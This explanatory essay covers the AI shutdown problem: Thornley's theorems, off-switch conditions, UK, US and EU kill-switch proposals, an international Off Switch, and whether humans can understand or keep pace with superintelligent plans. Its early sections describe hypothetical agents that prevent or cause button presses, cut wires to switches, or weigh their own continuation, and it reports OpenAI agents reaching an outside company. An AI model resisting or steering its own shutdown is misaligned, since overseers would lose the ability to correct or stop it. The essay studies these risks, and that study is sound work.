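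The bonus has to be exactly right. With a bonus of 6, the machine would still rather carry on, and with a bonus of 8, it would try to get someone to press the button. The bonus would also have to change with the machine's own estimates, because the designer's original figure would be too low if the machine found a better plan that made carrying on worth 9.

Even a perfect bonus gives the machine no reason to keep the button working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that Soares's group could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its off-switch and switching itself off. If a wire leading to the button got in the way of an indifferent machine's work, the machine would have no reason not to cut it. It would meet the condition about tolerating shutdown but not the one about repairing the button.

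### Thornley's theorems and the replies to them

Thornley asks how general the difficulty is. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement rules out a machine that is safe only because it does nothing. The results of Soares and his colleagues applied to agents that maximise expected utility, as the robot in the off-switch game does. Thornley proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. Roughly, and under certain conditions:

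1. An agent that would rather the button stayed unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent that would rather someone pressed it will try to bring that about.
2. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. An agent patient enough to be useful will accept costs now in order to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the higher the costs it will accept.

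Suppose that continuing to run is worth 10 to an agent and being shut down is worth 0. If the agent leaves its off button alone, there is a 10% chance that someone will press it, so the agent's expected value is 9. If interfering with the button would cut that chance to 2%, the expected value would rise to 9.8. The agent would therefore interfere as long as doing so meant giving up less than 0.8. If the risk of shutdown were a year away, an impatient agent might not bother, but a patient one would start preparing today. Designers can't simply train patience away, because it also makes an agent good at long projects.

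The theorems are most useful as a list of places to look for a solution, because an agent that reliably leaves the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. For example, one condition is that the agent cares only about what happens after its choice, not about whether it tampered with the button along the way. A designer might try to build an agent that objects to tampering itself. Thornley examined the conditions and found none that designers could clearly train a useful agent to violate and whose violation would also clearly help.

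He has since proposed a candidate. Designers would train an agent to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent would rather make ten chairs by noon than five, but would have no preference between stopping at noon with five chairs and carrying on until evening with twenty. With the finely balanced bonus, an agent is merely indifferent between two options, so it will start to prefer one if that option gets slightly better. This agent would still have no preference if it could make twenty-one chairs by evening. It would therefore work hard while it was running but ignore how its actions affected how long it ran.

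Thorstad doubts that the theorems support fears of an AI catastrophe. He distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once someone has made a request. His dog, for example, likes to eat disgusting things on walks but drops them when told to. A machine could similarly prefer to keep working but prefer to stop if asked. It would then stop when someone pressed the button. But just as a dog that always obeys may learn to eat out of earshot, the machine might still act beforehand to avoid being asked.

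Thorstad also argues that the usual arguments prove too little. To show that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, they would have to show that machines would resist shutdown even when their own actions were leading to one. Such a catastrophe would frustrate many goals, so a machine pursuing those goals would have reason to let people stop it. This is a good reply to the claim that any machine with goals would resist shutdown, but it helps less if the machine does not believe that its actions are leading to catastrophe. The machine and the people trying to switch it off would then disagree about the facts, and a machine that was 99.9% sure it was right would give their opinion very little weight.

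His other complaint is that the proposed solutions impose a high "safety tax", making AI systems noticeably worse at their work. If he is right, there will be a market for systems built without these solutions. Thornley also worries that if researchers can make agents shut down reliably only by making them much less useful, developers may build useful agents that do not shut down reliably. A law requiring every AI system to have an off-switch would not prevent this, since a machine can have a working switch and also a reason to keep people away from it.

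## Who holds the off-switch, and could they use it in time?

Even a machine that never resisted being switched off would keep running until somebody switched it off. An engineer at an AI company can stop a program she is supervising, and her managers can withdraw a model from all the company's customers. AI companies often rent their computers, in which case the firm that runs the data centre can also cut the power. A government may be able to order any of them to act, if the law allows it.

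These people know different things. The engineer may see that something is wrong but need permission to halt a product that earns millions of dollars a day. The data centre operator may be unable to tell whether a customer's model is translating letters or breaking into a bank, and a minister may first hear of the problem from the news.

### Five conditions for a working off-switch

An off-switch gives its holder a veto over an AI system only if five conditions hold:

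- The holder notices the problem while there is still time to act.
- The holder has the authority to stop the system, and other people will carry out the order.
- The holder can reach every running copy that could do the same harm.
- The holder can bear the cost of stopping.
- The holder is willing to stop it, even if rivals carry on or the AI argues against it.

If each of the five conditions independently had a 90% chance of holding, all five would hold only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In practice, the conditions affect one another. For example, the longer a problem goes unnoticed, the more copies of the AI there may be to shut down.

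OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had reached an outside company in July 2026, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. A faster off-switch would not have shortened that delay. Ordinary software has also done great damage much faster. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. Staff could have stopped it, but they spent most of that time looking for the cause, and one attempted fix made the losses worse.

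Clear legal authority doesn't guarantee that a decision will hold. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The board wasn't trying to stop a model, but a board that was would need its staff to carry out the order.

Organisations that use AI agents also have an off-switch, but only for their own agents. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises them to log what their agents do and to keep an emergency shutdown in case one behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. A retailer that follows this advice can stop its own ordering agent, but not the thousands of other agents running on the same model.

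### Cost and willingness

Stopping a system can be quick and still do a lot of damage. In May 2021, criminals broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the whole pipeline in little more than an hour, as a precaution. It took five days to restart it, and many petrol stations ran out of fuel. If a country relied on AI to run its hospitals, banks and power grid, a shutdown would do much more damage, and that damage would grow every year as people forgot how to do the work themselves.

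OpenAI paused training in September 2026, so a leading developer can be willing to stop. But pausing training is usually less damaging to a developer than withdrawing a finished model. The developer loses time and may fall behind its rivals, but customers can keep using existing models. A company's willingness to pause training is therefore weak evidence that it would shut down a product it depends on for income.

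A company may also have good financial reasons not to stop when everyone else would want it to. Suppose shutting down a model would cost its owner $5 billion, while carrying on has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society would be better off if the company stopped. But if the company could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss from carrying on is only $1 billion, which is less than the $5 billion it would lose by stopping.

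Ministers don't have the same financial interest, but they have other reasons to hesitate. If a minister prevented a disaster by shutting down a data centre, voters would see the disruption and might never believe that the disaster would have happened.

### What downloadable weights do to an off-switch

A company that runs a model only on computers it controls can find every copy, unless someone steals the weights or the model copies itself elsewhere. It loses that ability if it publishes the weights, and people who download them can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Taking the weights off its website later does not delete the copies other people already have.

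A company can lose control of a model's weights even if it never meant to publish them. In February 2023, Meta shared the weights of its language model LLaMA with approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but it had no way to find everyone who had saved one.

An order to data centres could still stop many copies of the largest published models, because these models need many specialised chips, which few people own. The order would do less to stop small models that run on a single computer, and as chips improve, a single computer will run more capable models.

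One argument for letting people have copies of a model that nobody else can stop is that a hospital could keep using its copy if the developer went bankrupt or fell out with the hospital's government. But criminals could keep using their copies too. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect that light regulation would probably lead to the open release of highly capable models, and warn that such models could help malicious people develop biological weapons.

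### The UK's dispute over a last-resort power

In 2026, members of both houses of the UK Parliament tried to give the government an off-switch by amending a cyber security bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward the MPs' version, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, with support from several parties. It would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems running in one.

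The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that important computer systems had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Such risks include large-scale disruption to essential services and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Much of the amendment is meant to ensure that an order would work in practice. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, provide a secure channel for the minister's orders and hold regular emergency exercises. They could not restart after a shutdown until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime.

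The amendment also limits the minister, who would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. If an operator broke the rules and the minister directly closed its premises or turned off its systems, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation.

The amendment defines an emergency in terms of AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to providers of essential services. The power might therefore not cover a model that a company was still testing in private, however dangerous it was.

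Peers also called for emergency powers, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The other half of the problem, in this view, is that British firms depend too much on foreign technology. Britain could use a kill switch to stop a foreign company's model within its borders, but not to make that company keep the model running if British hospitals needed it.

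On 11 September, the UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought switching off access would do little to protect people in Britain from superintelligences built in the US.

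This is a strong objection to relying on a national switch. If a model in another country attacked British computers, closing a data centre in Slough would not stop it. But it is a weaker objection to having a switch at all, since some emergencies could come from systems running in British data centres, and a switch that worked only on those would still be worth having.

The government's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with its other plans. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that, a week earlier, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Those restrictions wouldn't prevent misuse elsewhere either.

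Since then, the government has sought to learn more about AI systems. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled its own amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets a new clause from the same month as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Such powers would help a government notice a problem, though a foreign company might refuse to let the inspectors in.

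Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a House of Lords committee criticised the cyber security bill for falling short of the security standards the country needs, eight days before the bill faced a major vote on 24 November. The BBC had already judged that the last-resort power was unlikely to become law given the government's opposition.

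Sobel introduced a separate bill on 8 September that would go further and ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it and seek an international agreement, but the government opposed the bill. Its next debate was due on 13 November. A ban would remove the need to notice a dangerous system in time, but only in the UK.

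### The US bill and the EU's stop requirement

In the US, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the country. Unlike the British proposals, the bill would let companies decide whether to use the switch. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

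Paul worried that an open-ended rule could apply to search engines and medical software, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He suggested a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence and possible safeguards. Kennedy turned this down because he thought another study would cause more delay. The objection blocked the shortcut, but the Senate could still take up the bill in the usual way.

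Congress could meet Paul's objection by defining "advanced" narrowly. Fixing the companies' incentives would be harder. A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually stop it already, so the bill would mostly add a legal duty to keep that ability. It would not make a company more willing to use the switch when stopping the model would cost it billions of dollars. A required switch would also be little use in a model with published weights, because anyone who could alter the software could remove it.

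Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a way to stop "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for malfunctions, override their decisions and bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The safe state matters because just cutting the power could be dangerous if, for example, the system was controlling a chemical plant.

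Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the off-switch belongs to whoever is using the system. An employee at a bank can halt the program that scores its loan applications, but she cannot halt the same model at other banks. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the Act does not address the risk of an AI system escaping human control, and they call the practical effectiveness of its shutdown measures debatable. Article 14 would help most with ordinary failures in systems that remain where people installed them.

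### An international off-switch

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world stop dangerous AI development and deployment on demand. They want countries to eventually use it for a halt that could last decades. They also argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want humanity to have the option.

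The plan relies heavily on control of computer chips, because the thousands needed to train a leading model are hard to hide. Governments would need to know where these chips were and what they were being used for, and to keep watching after a halt began in case somebody broke it. Companies would have to protect the weights of their existing models and their secret training methods, since a thief could use these to continue development elsewhere. Countries would need to agree on which activities were dangerous, how to enforce the rules and what to do in an emergency.

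Barnett and Scher leave many of these matters as research questions, so the design of the Off Switch is not yet finished. It would resolve the Cabinet Office's complaint that people could carry on elsewhere only if every country with enough chips took part.

They rate the risks of losing control of AI, misuse and war as low under this plan. They rate the risk of "lock-in", where the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions such as a stable global dictatorship, as moderate. They rate a US government race to dominate AI as high-risk for loss of control, war and lock-in. These ratings are their own judgements, and the low ones make sense only if the switch works.

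The main objection to an international switch, which follows from the risk of lock-in, is that whoever held it would have great power over everyone else. Although the holder would have only a veto, being able to use it selectively would come close to steering what others do. If hospitals, banks and armies everywhere depended on AI, the holder could extract concessions from a country by threatening to shut down its data centres. The holder could also exempt its own projects and end up as the only party with advanced AI.

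Supporters can reply that power would also be concentrated without a switch, in whichever company or country built superintelligence first. They can also divide the switch between several holders. Suppose five countries share it. In a real emergency, each has an 80% chance of voting to stop, and in any given year, each has a 5% chance of wanting to stop AI for bad reasons. If they decide independently, the result depends on how many votes a shutdown requires:

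| Votes required | Chance of stopping in a real emergency | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | about 23% |
| 3 of 5 | about 94% | about 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | about 33% | almost zero |

Requiring three votes looks best here, but allies often vote together. If three of the countries always did, the chance of a wrongful stop would rise to 5%, and the chance of stopping in a real emergency would fall to 80%.

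Voting also takes time, so the countries could let any one of them order a 48-hour halt and require three votes to extend it. This would limit how far a single government could abuse the switch, although 48 hours without AI might be enough to decide a war.

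## Is there anything a human mind could never understand?

Overseers who are too slow to switch off an AI might be quicker next time, but more time wouldn't help them if their minds could never grasp what it was doing. People who think the human mind has no fixed limit deny that an AI's actions could be permanently beyond human understanding.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees thinks some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, disagrees in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage that *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces. He argues that if Rees means brains lack speed and memory, people can make up for that with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If Rees means a limit that no tool could ever overcome, Deutsch thinks he is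 claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch considers little better than believing in the supernatural.

Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, a 2019 essay, applies the same reasoning to machines with general intelligence. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. A universal computer can run any program, given enough memory and time.
2. Human brains are universal in this sense.
3. Finding and understanding explanations is a kind of computation.
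4. People can use tools to extend their speed and memory.
5. So no mind can understand anything that humans could not, in principle, understand too.

### What makes a computer universal

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a long tape divided into squares. It looks at one square at a time and follows a short table of rules. For example, a machine that adds one to a binary number could start at the right-hand end and follow two rules:

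- If the square holds a 1, change it to 0 and move one square left.
- If the square holds a 0 or nothing, write 1 and stop.

Given 1011, which is eleven in binary, the machine changes two 1s to 0s, changes the next 0 to 1 and stops. The tape now reads 1100, which is twelve.

That machine can do only one job. But Turing showed that a single machine could read any other machine's rules from its tape and then do whatever that machine would do. Computer scientists call such a machine universal. This is why a phone can switch from playing chess to translating Greek without any change to its parts. A home computer from the 1980s could run a modern AI model if it had enough storage and time.

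There is a good case for the second step, because Turing modelled his machine on a clerk working with pencil and paper. Anyone who can follow the two rules above could run any program by hand, given enough paper and time. For the third step, Deutsch relies on the principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. A brain is a physical object, so whatever it does when it understands something would also be a computation.

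Turing proved that even a universal computer can't correctly predict, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Dwarkesh Patel asked in his podcast interview *David Deutsch* whether some problems might be insoluble. Deutsch replied that if a law of physics contained a function nobody could compute, physicists could still write the function as f(x) and study its properties. A superintelligence couldn't compute the function either, so this kind of limit would give it no advantage over people.

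### Memory and time

No brain has unlimited memory or time. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that Deutsch confuses being universal in theory with performing well in practice, since two universal computers can differ enormously in what they get done. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, Harris (2016) asked Deutsch why a superintelligent alien might not find people as hard to teach as chickens, and Deutsch named memory and speed as the two important caveats to his argument. He and his critics disagree about how much these limits matter.

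If a computer carries out 10¹⁵ steps in one second, a person doing one step per second without sleeping would need about 32 million years to repeat that work. Eight billion people who could divide the steps perfectly between them would still need about a day and a half.

Limited memory raises a similar problem. Deutsch imagines an alien whose explanation takes up a terabyte, more than a brain can hold. Reading a terabyte of plain English non-stop at 250 words a minute would take over 1,200 years. Deutsch answers that people could enhance their brains to hold the explanation, which would break no law of physics.

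Harris pressed Deutsch on speed. If AIs thought a million times faster than people, they would do about 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Deutsch replied that they would be one year ahead first, and people could still catch up with their ideas then. But at that speed, the AIs would be a year ahead after about 32 seconds. He added that slower versions of the technology would come first and that people could use them as brain add-ons. The theory of computation can't support that forecast about the order in which inventions will arrive.

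### Following a program without understanding it

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write good answers without knowing what the questions or answers mean. Searle was arguing that computers don't understand anything. Many philosophers reply that the man and the rule book together might understand Chinese, even though the man himself does not.

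Someone working through a superintelligence's program by hand would be in the same position. They could get every step right and still have no idea what the program was planning. So being able to run any program doesn't show that people can understand whatever the program understands. Deutsch quotes Einstein as saying that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. One commenter on the passage from Deutsch's book makes a similar point, that the pencil helped because the important results ended up back in Einstein's head, where he could reason with them.

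Deutsch's remarks about chimpanzees raise a further difficulty. He told Harris that a chimpanzee's brain could probably hold the knowledge needed to learn language if someone implanted it surgically. If so, chimpanzees have good enough hardware, but no chimpanzee will ever learn quantum theory on its own, because it lacks the right program and can't write it. A superintelligence could similarly have ideas that people could understand only after something else had rewritten their brains.

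Deutsch would answer that humans, unlike chimpanzees, already have the program needed to create explanations. He thinks this ability comes all at once, and that whoever has it can explain anything. But this is a conjecture about human minds and doesn't follow from Turing's proof. He told Patel that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble. He argues for it on the grounds that people who call a problem insoluble rarely explain why. It is fair to ask them for an explanation when they call a particular problem insoluble. But the lack of one is a weaker argument that no insoluble problems exist, because a mind with a blind spot might be unable to explain the blind spot.

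### Can everyone learn everything?

If humans are universal explainers, anybody without serious brain damage should be able to learn whatever the cleverest people can. Patel doubted this. He pointed out that 21% to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national survey of adult literacy, which meant they couldn't do things like add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing.

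Deutsch said they could. He accepts that brain damage can limit what a person learns, but he thinks a quarter of the population is far too many for brain damage to explain. He thinks the difference must lie in their "software", meaning their knowledge, interests and culture. He compared them to his colleague Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak.

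Patel then cited the case of identical twins who grow up in different families. He said their IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly the same as between one person's scores on two different days. This is easy to explain if genes affect how well brains work. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere, and that adults might treat both twins alike because of some shared trait that no researcher has thought to measure. Patel, who has also written an essay against the universal explainer hypothesis, objected that nobody has identified this trait.

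Deutsch's answer may be right, but it defends his theory with a cause that nobody has found. The literacy figures are weaker evidence against him, because people can read badly for many reasons, such as leaving school early or being new to English. Even if every difference between people were a difference in software, some of that software might take longer than a lifetime to change. An adult who needed sixty years of study to follow an AI's plan couldn't supervise that AI in the meantime.

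### What complexity theory adds

Turing's theory deals with whether a computer can solve a problem at all. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to how many steps the solution takes. Complexity theory studies how that number grows with the size of the problem.

For some problems, such as multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in school, the number of steps grows like n². For others, such as trying every setting of n on-off switches, the obvious method takes 2ⁿ steps, so adding one to n doubles the work. The table compares a person doing one step per second on a problem of the first kind with a computer doing 10¹⁵ steps per second on one of the second kind.

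| Size of problem (n) | Person, n² steps | Computer, 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | under 2 minutes | about a trillionth of a second |
| 50 | 42 minutes | about 1 second |
| 100 | under 3 hours | about 40 million years |

With 100 switches, the computer with a bad method can't finish in any practical amount of time, even though the person with a good method finishes in an afternoon. Making the computer a million times faster would let it handle only about 20 more switches in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A superintelligence would therefore face limits too. Aaronson stresses that the problems complexity theorists call intractable are generally at least as hard for people as for computers.

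Insight can solve some problems faster than computing speed alone. Aaronson gives the example of fitting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes, with no more than one in each hole. A person sees at once that this is impossible, but standard puzzle-solving programs would try one arrangement after another for an astronomically long time. In 2011 he thought humans might still have an advantage on problems with this kind of higher-level structure, such as proving a great theorem. That advantage has since shrunk because AI has become much better at mathematics.

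Complexity theory also offers overseers some hope, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A completed Sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve. The same is true of mathematical proofs, if each line follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. The "P versus NP" question is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It was still open at the start of December 2026, but nearly all experts assume the answer is no.

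If they are right, people could sometimes confirm a superintelligence's answer to a question they could never have answered themselves. This would work for a proof but less well for an economic policy, because nobody can quickly test whether a policy will turn out well in twenty years. People could also check every line of a proof without understanding why the theorem is true.

Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a method that gives answers in a reasonable time. Someone who needed a thousand years with a dictionary to reply to a greeting in Spanish would not know Spanish, even if the reply was perfect. By that standard, a person who would need 32 million years to work out a machine's plan doesn't understand the plan in any sense that would help them stop it.

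### Problems, mysteries and cognitive closure

Some philosophers think humans could never understand certain truths, even with unlimited time. Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that theory. A monkey's mind, for instance, is closed to the theory of electrons. McGinn sees no reason to think humans are the only species without such limits.

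McGinn thinks that human minds cannot understand how brains produce consciousness. People can examine their own experiences by introspection, but they learn nothing about neurons that way. They can also study neurons, but they observe only more physical activity. McGinn argues that neither method can reach the property that connects experience to neural activity. He is nonetheless sure that the property exists and is not miraculous.

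Monkeys can't understand electrons, but that doesn't make electrons supernatural. The limit is in the monkey's mind, and a truth that humans couldn't grasp might be as ordinary as electrons are. This is a reply to Deutsch's claim that any incomprehensible part of the world would be supernatural.

The linguist Noam Chomsky separates problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he says that the existence of mysteries should be a truism to anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that let people grow arms also prevent them from growing wings, and he expects mental abilities to be limited in the same way. Rats can learn many mazes, but no training will teach them one where the right turns come at prime-numbered junctions, because they lack the concept of a prime number. He mentions Deutsch's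 book as an example of the view he rejects.

Daniel Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the comparison with animals fails. A monkey can't understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer. People can ask how brains produce consciousness, and they can produce and understand an endless variety of new sentences, any of which might contain the answer. He did expect that people would never learn some things, but only because the universe will run down first.

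McGinn had already argued that a mind might recognise a problem without being able to solve it, as young children sometimes do. That is possible, so Dennett hasn't ruled out closure. But puzzled children usually grow up to understand the answer, so they are a poor example of a permanent limit. And while rats have made no progress with prime numbers, human science has gone far beyond anything evolution prepared people for.

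Part of the dispute is about what counts as understanding. Isaac Newton could calculate the effects of gravity, but he thought it absurd that one object could pull on another across empty space. According to Chomsky, later scientists never removed the absurdity, but stopped demanding that the world make sense and settled for theories that did. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* makes a similar complaint about quantum mechanics, saying that physicists accept the theory because it works. Deutsch thinks that quantum mechanics makes perfect sense if there are many parallel universes. In a review titled *The Beginning of Infinity*, Barnum (2012), a fellow physicist, finds that Deutsch doesn't do justice to the alternatives.

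*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) argues, against McGinn, that people might be able to state a correct theory even if they could never get an intuitive feel for it. Being able to state the theory may be enough for people overseeing an AI. An engineer who can calculate that a machine's plan would overload the power grid has a good reason to stop the plan, even if the machine's reasoning makes no intuitive sense to her.

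The examples on McGinn's side also have little to do with control. Solving the mystery of consciousness wouldn't by itself help a superintelligence keep people away from an off-switch. Closure would be dangerous if it covered something useful in a conflict, such as a weapon whose workings no human could ever understand, but neither McGinn nor Chomsky gives a reason to expect that.

### The claim that minds exceed machines

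Deutsch thinks that people and machines are equal in principle. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose made the bolder claim that human minds can do something no computer can. They relied on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Roughly, if a set of formal rules is rich enough for arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never leads to a contradiction, it can't be used to prove its own consistency. Lucas and Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that such rules are consistent, so their minds can't run on such rules.

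The standard objection is that mathematicians have no infallible way of seeing this. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it. Humans make mistakes, and if a computer may make mistakes too, Gödel's theorem no longer shows a difference between them.

Aaronson adds that any conversation two people could have is finite. In principle, a computer could store every possible conversation in a table, with a suitable reply at each point. The table would be far too big to fit in the universe, but because it is possible in principle, no theorem about what computers can do in principle could rule out a machine that talks exactly like a person. Penrose would have to show that every such machine must be impossibly large or slow, and nobody knows how to prove that.

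Anyone defending the human mind also has to choose between Penrose and Deutsch. Deutsch's argument requires that thinking is computation, and Penrose denies it.

### Understanding eventually and understanding in time

If Deutsch is right, a person could come to understand any plan a superintelligence made, given enough time, paper and perhaps a better brain, but might not understand it in time to respond. A chess beginner and a grandmaster would both be universal explainers, but the beginner would still lose a game between them. She might come to see why each of the grandmaster's moves was good, but only after years of study.

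People could fully understand the faulty trading software at Knight Capital, since people had written it. But the staff did not find the cause while the firm lost money for 45 minutes.

A machine might not need to understand anything, in Deutsch's sense, to beat humans. Deutsch holds that general intelligence consists mainly of choosing one's own motivations, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Chess programs don't choose their own motivations, yet they beat every human player. When Patel asked about a narrow AI that made a trillion dollars on the stock market, Deutsch replied that the valuable idea would be its inventor's. He may be right about who deserves the credit, but the people on the other side of those trades would still have lost money.

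Deutsch doesn't claim that universality makes people safe. Harris asked him to separate the claim that people could in principle bridge any gap in understanding from the claim that AI will turn out well. Deutsch agreed that the first is about "what must be so" and the second about what is available "if we play our cards right". He thought both success and failure were plausible.

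## Can human minds keep pace with machines in practice?

Even if people could eventually understand anything, as Deutsch argues, they might not do it in time, partly because neurons are slower than computer hardware. A neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, while a computer processor runs through about 3 billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as many. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, while light travels along an optical fibre at about 200 million metres per second, more than a million times as fast.

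It doesn't follow that a computer thinks ten million times as fast. The brain has about 86 billion neurons working at once, and each can pass signals to thousands of others, whereas a transistor only switches on or off. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating the brain's computing power and judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match it, given the right software. A single Nvidia H100 chip, launched in 2022, does roughly that many. The comparison is loose, because nobody knows how much of the brain's activity matters for thought.

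Estimates of the brain's storage vary even more. Thomas Bartol and colleagues (2015) measured synapses, the junctions between neurons, in rat brain tissue. They found about 26 distinguishable sizes, so each synapse could store about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). A human brain with 10¹⁴ synapses could then have a physical capacity of almost 60 terabytes. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer instead estimated what people retain over a lifetime, based on how much they remembered in experiments, and got about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

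### Ten bits per second

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" (2024) that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second.

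A fast typist, for example, produces about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Hitting a key harder adds no information, because the text stays the same. Zheng and Meister also looked at people who memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or 65 bits, and one champion memorised it in about 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

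Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that the brain processes more than 10 bits per second, because the estimate leaves out much of what it does, such as constantly controlling posture and movement. The figure also doesn't measure how hard a thought is, since a mathematician who thinks for a month and then writes one line has a rate close to zero.

Stopping a machine takes only one bit, so 10 bits per second is enough to use an off-switch, but it is much too slow to follow everything a machine does. If an AI model writes 50 words a second and its overseer reads 250 words a minute, the model writes 12 times as fast as the overseer reads. A company running a thousand copies would need 12,000 people reading without a break to keep up.

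### What Go and chess players learned from machines

People can partly make up for being slower by learning from the machines that beat them. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and professionals have since trained with programs stronger than any human. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They rated each move by using a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. A smaller difference meant a better move.

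The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and those new moves got better. The timing fits the idea that the programs caused the improvement, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove it. Some of the improvement may be imitation, since the program that graded the moves resembled the ones players had studied. The best players improved, but top programs still beat them.

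Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people a machine's ideas more directly. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and looked for patterns in its internal activity that corresponded to strategic concepts. They kept the concepts that seemed new compared with human games and that another program could learn from a few examples. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that used these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then attempted fresh positions. All four did better on the fresh positions than on the first set.

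Four players are too few to show how large the effect is. Schut and colleagues had also discarded concepts that were hard to teach, so the result doesn't establish how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. But it does show that experts can learn some of a stronger machine's concepts from well-chosen examples.

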